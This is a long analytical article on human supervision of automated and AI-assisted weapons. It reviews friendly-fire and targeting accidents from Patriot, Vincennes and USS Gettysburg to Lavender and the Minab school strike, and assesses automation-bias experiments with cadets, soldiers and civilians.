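The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses behind the shootdowns. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, which training exercises had already shown. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

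The board's figures show why the last point matters. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognises every missile and mistakes one sortie in 4,500 for a missile. It then raises nine correct alarms and about nine false ones, so a crew that trusts every alarm is wrong about half the time. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, about 99% of the same software's alarms would have been correct. The crew needs to know which situation it is in, because the alarm looks the same in both.

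The Army had made its crews less able to judge the automated system's output. Hawley reports that it cut their training and experience after 1991, and that the training focused on rote drills. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He also described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

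Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules classify it differently. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when they can trust the software, and engineers to let users test designs while they can still be changed. He is not a neutral judge of whether the Army should have listened to warnings about automatic mode, because he had given one himself in an unpublished 1992 paper. But an Army specialist who investigated the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

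The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, though, it had not lengthened training much, and crews still made similar mistakes when a test included unscripted events.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655. About four minutes later the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

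The ship's Aegis combat system could run an engagement automatically, but in this case a person gave the order. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew told Rogers that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

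The sailors made mistakes, but the Aegis display made their job harder. It didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, told *Machine Failing* that he had screamed at his boss over the missing indicator in the 1970s.

Another possible cause is a reassigned track number. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474. It may then have merged that track with one from a nearby American ship, which used the number 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen that the Navy aircraft was descending and could have taken it for the airliner. Alternatively, the crew may have misread the decreasing distance to the airliner as its altitude. Either mistake would have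 been easier to catch if Aegis had alerted the crew to the new number or shown an arrow for climb or descent.

The official inquiry focused on the crew. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the report and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis. RCA's absence suits the study's theory that the way the Pentagon buys software is to blame, but the count is easy to check. The defence secretary approved the findings and withdrew an administrative censure of one person, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Navy later funded research on how crews make decisions under stress.

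### A gun accident in South Africa

In the Patriot and Aegis accidents, people chose the wrong target or released a weapon they didn't mean to fire. The accident in October 2007 at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground, was different. A twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise and fired into the soldiers nearby, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen.

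Journalists initially suspected the gun's software, and people still cite the accident in arguments about killer robots. The South African army blamed a mechanical failure that nobody had detected. It is unclear from public accounts whether a computer was steering the gun at the time, and those accounts contain far less technical evidence than the Patriot and Vincennes inquiries. If the army is right, better supervision of the targeting would have made no difference, and the soldiers instead needed a physical stop to keep the barrels from turning towards them, and perhaps a safer place to stand.

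### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea with a missile. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. Another missile from the ship missed a second F/A-18 by one or two plane-lengths. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

Gettysburg uses Aegis, like the Vincennes, and again the captain decided to fire. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had just sent drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier group in answer to American strikes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe what the Navy's investigation found:

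- The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening.
- The ship's IFF equipment was faulty, and the sailors on duty didn't know.
- A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had reduced their radar coverage until shortly before the shots.
- The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.
- Sailors believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the returning jets appeared as "unknown" and then as enemy missiles.

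Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The two missiles were about a minute apart, so even a fast order might have come too late for the second jet.

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending. The Navy's announcement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak cohesion and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes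 forcefully enough as causes, but leaves out the faulty equipment.

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. Since the accident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. A captain who knows that his IFF is broken can hold fire on an unknown aircraft, but this crew acted on incomplete information that they believed was complete, as did the soldiers who later shot down a border agency's drone in Texas.

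| Accident | Mode | Who had authority | Main causes found | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Fired on the captain's order | Captain | Misread data, stress; later studies add poor displays | Research on decisions under stress |
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew fired; mode not stated in the British summary | Battery crew, in self-defence | Broad missile criteria, failed IFF, isolated battery | IFF checks, cockpit warnings |
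| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Tactical director | False missile track, misunderstood order | Air Force control of shots, new training |
| South African gun, 2007 | Unclear | Unclear from public accounts | Mechanical failure, according to the army; software suspected in the press | No technical remedy clear from public accounts |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Fired on the captain's order | Captain | Faulty IFF and data link, poor joint training | Software fixes, retraining |

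### The missing denominator

Accident inquiries can explain a mistake in detail, but they can't show how often automated air defences make mistakes, because investigators would also need to know how many times the weapon and its crew acted correctly.

Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends heavily on the denominator. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft that year, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three out of twelve, but its third case is an American F-16 that fired at a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. Dividing the two shootdowns by 41,000 sorties gives an error rate of one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the rate one in a million or lower.

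All these rates describe the same weapon in the same month. The 18% is the most useful figure for a commander deciding whether to believe an alarm. A pilot would care more about the risk per flight, which was one in 20,500 across all sorties. Many of those sorties never went near a battery, so the risk was higher for pilots who did.

The most important missing number is how often operators saw that the software was wrong and held fire. When they do, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry. The published record therefore consists mostly of cases in which supervision failed, so it can't establish whether supervision is generally useful. Researchers can count both successes and failures in a laboratory, but their volunteers aren't under fire.

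Records of near misses would help, but armed forces seldom publish them. Hawley heard anecdotes of close calls with Patriot in 1991, and pilots in 2003 feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. Neither source gives a count. The public knows about the second and third jets off Yemen because Gettysburg hit the first one. One pilot shared an account with squadron mates, and someone else posted it on social media before the Navy released its report. Investigators attributed the disclosures to aircrew being upset that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat.

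Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the inquiries. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about Gettysburg. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's defence bill could fill part of the gap, if the armed services reported honestly and recorded ordinary successes too.

### Losses that automation may have prevented

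These inquiries also omit the people an automated defence saves. None of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. That is one of the few published counts of correct decisions not to shoot.

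A missile that gets through can kill many more people than the three airmen who died in the two shootdowns. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had lost precision because it had run too long without a restart. Engineers had already written a correction, but nobody had treated it as urgent. If one of the nine missiles in 2003 would have hit a similar target, Patriot probably saved more people than it killed by mistake.

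Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, was less impressed. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), she points out that Iraq fired no Scuds this time, only slower missiles that were easier to hit. She adds that Patriot couldn't handle low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board replies that the ballistic missiles were still fairly hard to hit, because they flew short distances and Patriot had to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons. Success counts have misled people before, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well Patriot had worked in 1991.

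Even if all nine interceptions succeeded, they show only that having Patriot was useful. They don't show the value of letting it fire automatically, because no one compared the results with those of the same batteries in semi-automatic mode. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks some attacks require a high level of automation. Operators who had to approve each shot against a large salvo of ballistic missiles could fall behind, as could supervisors who trusted the software too little and kept interrupting it.

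A stricter rule on automatic fire would have prevented the Tornado's loss more easily than the F/A-18's. Crews could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and taken longer to decide whether to fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles, though a real one would then have had more time to reach them. But the F/A-18 was misidentified as a ballistic missile, the type of target for which automatic fire makes most sense.

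The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, chose the strictest rule after the second shootdown, barring crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so it remained unknown whether crews could have got permission in time.

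## Experiments on people who supervise AI targeting

Experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people correctly overrule a machine. Accident inquiries seldom record those cases. The experimental results differ widely. In one study, civilians deferred to a machine's random advice in most cases where they disagreed with it. In newer studies, military volunteers seldom followed wrong advice, and some seem to have ignored the software altogether.

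### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile:

1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to compare a partly obscured aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and give an answer.
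2. An adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own answer. In about one trial in nine, no advice came.
3. If there was advice, the participant could keep the first answer or change it.

The AI's advice was right only about half the time. In the easier trials, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and civilians in 9.0%. The totals used to calculate those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

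The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so they can't be sure. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The estimates of 8% and 18% adjust for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

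The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets who had already given the correct answer when the AI agreed with them. They had nothing to change, but the analysis counts them as rejecting the advice. The cadets did about 524 easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easier trials × 4/9 with AI advice), and the analysis contains 516. It should contain only about half of them if it covered only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The study is therefore much weaker evidence on algorithm aversion than on people following bad advice.

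A larger study did find aversion among soldiers. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with Israeli military personnel. The experiments had 2,015 participants in total, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he calls the work "a single study with clear limitations". One limitation is that approval rates don't show whether reviewers can tell good targets from bad ones.

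*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested that more directly. In it, 81 officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera. The cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of AI recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

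The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

If the study's statistical model is a standard logit, its estimates imply that cadets viewing the sharper footage made the correct decision about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera, meaning they shot the man with the camera in roughly seven cases out of ten. A correct label could have prevented many of those shots, but the cadets apparently made little use of it. However, with only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

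Soldiers may also doubt that a machine is fit to give moral advice. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on military dilemmas from a robot or a human. Several questioned the robot's moral understanding, and none wrote that they had followed its advice blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the aircraft task, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

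### Civilians and a robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 university students and one with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking the people there as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians.

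A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases and the online adults in 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% among the adults, whose final accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

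Participants reversed wrong first answers as well as correct ones. If the students' first answers were as accurate in the disagreements as they were overall, the published figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation fails for the online adults, because it implies that they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite.

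If you and a robot judge independently and disagree, it makes sense to follow whichever of you is right more often. The online adults rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so their choices followed from what they believed. They never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. The experiment therefore shows how readily people credit a machine with skill when it has no track record, even after it has told them that it can make mistakes.

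Different tasks probably explain much of the gap between this study and the West Point one. Cadets could look at the aircraft's tail again, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a brief glimpse. Those who gave in to the robot had been about 50% confident in their first answer, compared with about 66% for those who resisted. The two studies' percentages also measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the West Point estimates include trials in which the AI's wrong advice matched the participant's own wrong answer.

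### Does knowing about AI help?

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from an earlier study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little overestimate their understanding. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore make an operator worse at supervising it. But the finding is a correlation, and the study included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000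 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. If the reviewer catches one error in five, the reviewer still approves 8 wrong targets. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) relays testimony that a system used in Gaza had an error rate of about 10% and that checks took about 20 seconds, though Israel disputes that account.

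The table compares four reviewers of the same 100 proposals.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Catches one error in five, approves all right targets | 8 | 90 | 8.2% |
| Rejects one proposal in five at random | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Catches four errors in five, rejects one right target in ten | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |

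The reviewer who rejects at random turns down ten times as many proposals as the one who catches two errors, yet the strikes that the random reviewer approves are as likely to be wrong as if nobody had checked them. The Israeli participants' reluctance to approve the software's targets is therefore not reassuring by itself. It would reduce the number of strikes, but it would make the remaining strikes more accurate only if reviewers rejected wrong targets more often than correct ones.

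An inspector can also use approval records alone to work out the most errors a reviewer could have caught. A reviewer who rejects 2 proposals in 100 caught at most 2 errors. If tests show that the software is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer approved at least 8 wrong targets, however carefully they looked.

A second reviewer who also catches one error in five would reduce the 8 wrong targets to 6.4 if the two worked independently. The reduction would be smaller if both were looking at the same misleading screen.

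Better software makes the reviewer's job harder. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people consistently made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If engineers cut the software's error rate from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only one in twenty, about 0.95% of the proposals are still wrong after review. The weapon is far safer than before, but the human check contributes almost nothing to the improvement. If the enemy then changes its equipment and the software starts to fail, the reviewer has little practice in spotting its mistakes.

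A reviewer who sees only what the software shows also can't correct its omissions. For example, an air-defence operator who checks only the software's alarms can't catch a missile that didn't trigger one. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that software that filters options narrows a commander's choice before the commander knows there is a choice to make. The aircraft task couldn't test for such omissions, because participants could change an answer only after an adviser had given its own.

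### Remedies

People warned that an AI is fallible have responded in opposite ways. Holbrook's participants heard the warning from the robot itself and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. The Australian cadets were warned in their briefing and seem to have disregarded even correct labels. A general warning doesn't help people decide which advice to distrust.

Kahn and colleagues told participants either that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that this was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while civilians responded to the two almost equally. The researchers take this as a sign that cadets place their trust sensibly. That could well be true in service, but both advisers in the experiment were wrong equally often,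 so the descriptions gave cadets no information about which was more accurate. An officer who exaggerated a system's test record could presumably get the same response.

In the Israeli study, more detailed information about a target removed the preference for human intelligence. According to the abstract, such explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. The explanations would clearly be a success if people approved more of the right targets and fewer of the wrong ones, but closing the gap in approval rates doesn't show that they did. Kahn and colleagues, however, cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

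Making the machine less humanlike barely reduced how often people deferred to it. Holbrook's online participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements, and to a plain device that showed its answer in a text box in 65.1%.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only if they ask for it. It reduced over-reliance in a study of healthy meal planning, but they didn't test it on targeting. Their own results give some reason to doubt that it would help, because every participant committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and the robot still swayed people whose first answer was little more than a guess.

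*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, under time pressure. Time pressure didn't make them fall for wrong AI advice more often, but they gave the advice more weight, and their performance suffered more when it was wrong. The AI also seemed to reduce the general decline in performance that time pressure caused. A commander who gives operators more time might therefore see less damage from each mistake, even if the number of mistakes stayed the same. This is an inference from medicine, where decisions are usually less urgent than in missile defense.

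### From volunteers to crews

Online experiments on civilians can show how people treat a machine they know nothing about, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained crew will make a particular mistake. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers and police officers.

Cadets are a closer match to real operators, but most have never supervised a weapon in combat. At West Point, 44.6% of the invited students volunteered, for a small amount of course credit. Serving soldiers may know their systems better, or they may have learned the wrong lesson about them, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did when the Army taught them to trust the computer. People may also be more careful when they know that researchers are studying their decisions, while anger could make them less careful in a war. A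 commenter on Schneier's post reports that, in *Black Box Warfare*, participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

The most important difference between the experiments and real service may be how often the AI is wrong. In the West Point experiment, it was wrong about half the time, so even a short session contained many mistakes to catch. If it had been wrong once in 100 trials, the 516 trials in the main analysis would have included about five mistakes, too few to compare cadets with civilians. People check software least when it is nearly always right, and a real crew might work with such software for weeks. In this respect, the experiments with cadets may make human supervision look better than it would be in service.

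## What current wars show about human control

In a war, usually only the side that fired knows whether a person or the software picked the target, and it may have reasons to keep quiet. Public information comes from official statements, physical inspections of recovered weapons, named witnesses, anonymous interviews and manufacturers. An inspection can show what a weapon is able to do, but rarely what it did in a particular attack. An anonymous insider may know what happened, but outsiders can't check the account. A manufacturer may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics.

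### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on its use in Libya the year before, when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli. The panel said that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the retreating soldiers and their convoys, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

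The panel didn't establish that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, though many news outlets presented this as the first such killing. It gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack, and didn't explain how it knew which mode the Kargu-2s were in. Its use of the word "or" means that piloted drones could have caused all the casualties. The panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the soldiers, which suggests an operator, but it described the munition as able to "fire, forget and find", which suggests there wasn't one.

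The panel's job was to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Libya, so it needed to show only that someone had delivered the weapon. Photographs of remnants are good evidence of that. The panel's claim about autonomy is an official statement with no published evidence to support it.

Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. STM had advertised the Kargu's machine-learning software, but that doesn't contradict him, because software can recognise a vehicle and still require an operator's approval to attack. However, his denial is a manufacturer's claim and doesn't prove that every Kargu-2 in Libya worked that way.

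### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

There is much better evidence from Ukraine for a more limited kind of autonomy, called terminal guidance. Jamming is usually worst near the target, and a small drone also tends to lose its signal as it descends behind trees or buildings. Terminal guidance lets it finish the attack anyway:

1. The pilot flies the drone by video link and looks for a target.
2. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and confirms the attack.
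3. The software stores what the vehicle looks like and finds the same pattern in each new camera frame.
4. The software steers to keep the vehicle in the centre of the picture.
5. The link drops, and the drone flies on until it hits.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its module can guide a drone over the last 500 metres. A person has chosen the target, so the drone is still semi-autonomous under the American definition.

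The pilot may not see the target clearly from that distance. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide. At 500 metres, a lorry 5 metres long covers about 11 pixels, which may be too few to distinguish an army lorry from a civilian one. At 100 metres it covers about 55. If the link has gone by then, the clearer picture reaches only the drone's software, which checks whether this is the same object, not whether it is a lawful target. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack.

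In a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and reduces the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These estimates agree fairly well, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%. But the figures rest largely on interviews with Ukrainians who build, buy or use the technology, so they are less reliable than results from a controlled trial would be.

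Ukraine attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 with remotely piloted drones. Its security service, the SBU, said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and that their warheads went off automatically when they reached their designated targets. This account comes from the attacker, which had reason to advertise its technology. Even if it is entirely accurate, people had chosen the targets.

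### Systems that may choose their own targets

The evidence that drones in Ukraine also pick their own targets is weaker. In 2023 the company behind the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that Ukraine had used the drone for autonomous attacks on a small scale, and that it could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. Nobody outside the company and the units involved could confirm this.

The Russian V2U drone provides better evidence because people have taken it apart. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the parts of a V2U and said the drone could use AI to search for and select targets by itself. The parts included an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to analyse video on board.

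Other specialists can check a list of the V2U drone's parts against other wrecks, even if the list comes from Ukraine. But the parts alone can't show whether the drone chooses targets, because the same computer could compare the ground below with stored images to navigate without satellites, or keep following a vehicle that a pilot has marked. An inspector would need the drone's software to show that it chooses targets, and also a record of the flight to show that it chose one in combat.

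Swarming software is a different case, because it can divide up the work without choosing the target. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on software by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, which a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used more than 100 times. According to the company and the officer, people choose the target, and the software determines which drone in a group, typically of three, strikes and when. If they are right, the software controls the moment of the explosion, which matters to anyone standing near the target.

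Later reporting has not made this much clearer. Anews wrote in November 2026 that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. There is good evidence that drones complete attacks on targets a human has picked, and some evidence that a few can look for targets themselves. There is still no public evidence that one of them has killed a person nobody selected.

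### Lavender in Gaza

Decision-support systems raise a separate problem, because people carry out the attacks with ordinary weapons. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers said the army had used in Gaza. All six spoke anonymously and said they had served in the war.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it listed about 37,000 people as suspected militants, which is not the number attacked. Early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred, found about 90% of the identifications correct, and then let officers use the list widely. The other 10% included people with a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before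 authorising a strike, mainly to check that it was a man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can also hold scores, and officers can skip a careful check that the rules require. They conflict on whether the software predicted who was a militant. A 2023 lecture makes the broadest form of the denial harder to accept. In it, an Israeli intelligence officer whom the Guardian identified as Colonel Yoav described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group based on the members the army already knew. He was speaking about an earlier operation,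 so the lecture doesn't confirm the figures for Lavender.

If the error rate was 10% across the full list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. A 20-second check of everyone listed would take one person about 206 hours. Five minutes each would take about 3,080 hours, or ten working days for 39 people. An army at war could probably find 39 reviewers, so if the officers' account is right, commanders chose the pace and the software did not require it. Automation-bias experiments don't capture this well, because their participants decide for themselves how much to trust the machine, while the officers said their institution had already decided that for them.

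### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

Iranian officials initially claimed that the strike killed between 168 and 180 people. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the government had confirmed any number (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren.

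It is also fairly clear that the United States fired the missile. Amnesty International USA identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, using video, satellite images, photographs of remnants and interviews with three people who had direct information. Shalev writes that only the United States was firing Tomahawks in that war, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

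The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so it is hard to dismiss the mission as biased toward Tehran.

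The Pentagon's investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command. By September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on, and it does not appear to have published the report by early December. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, which wouldn't help much if the Pentagon kept calling the investigation unfinished.

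### Did AI cause the error at Minab?

Most of what outsiders know about AI's role comes from anonymous officials involved in the inquiry, quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials focus on Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff prepare and manage attacks. The article also quotes Palantir and people close to the company.

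| Claim | Kind of source |
|---|---|
| The site went into Maven already classified, wrongly, as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Anonymous officials in the inquiry |
| The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day | Anonymous officials in the inquiry |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence | Anonymous officials in the inquiry |
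| Palantir is not responsible for the underlying data, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault | Maker's claim |
| Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has caught some anomalies | Anonymous person familiar with the matter |

If these claims are right, the school was treated as a base because people had recorded the site as military years earlier and nobody corrected the record, not because AI misidentified it. Walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

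The evidence ties AI to the failure to catch the error. Staff thought the software would notice stale information, and Palantir thought the government was responsible for the information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out this situation, in which the makers and users of a system each leave a check to the other. It isn't clear why staff expected Maven to notice stale information, or whether the school was recommended by AI or put on the list by ordinary database functions. NDTV mentions that Anthropic's tools were in use for operations against Iran, but this is not evidence that they had anything to do with this target.

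The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Officials also blamed the mistake at Minab on the rush to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours and on the loss of staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and the team did not review the school.

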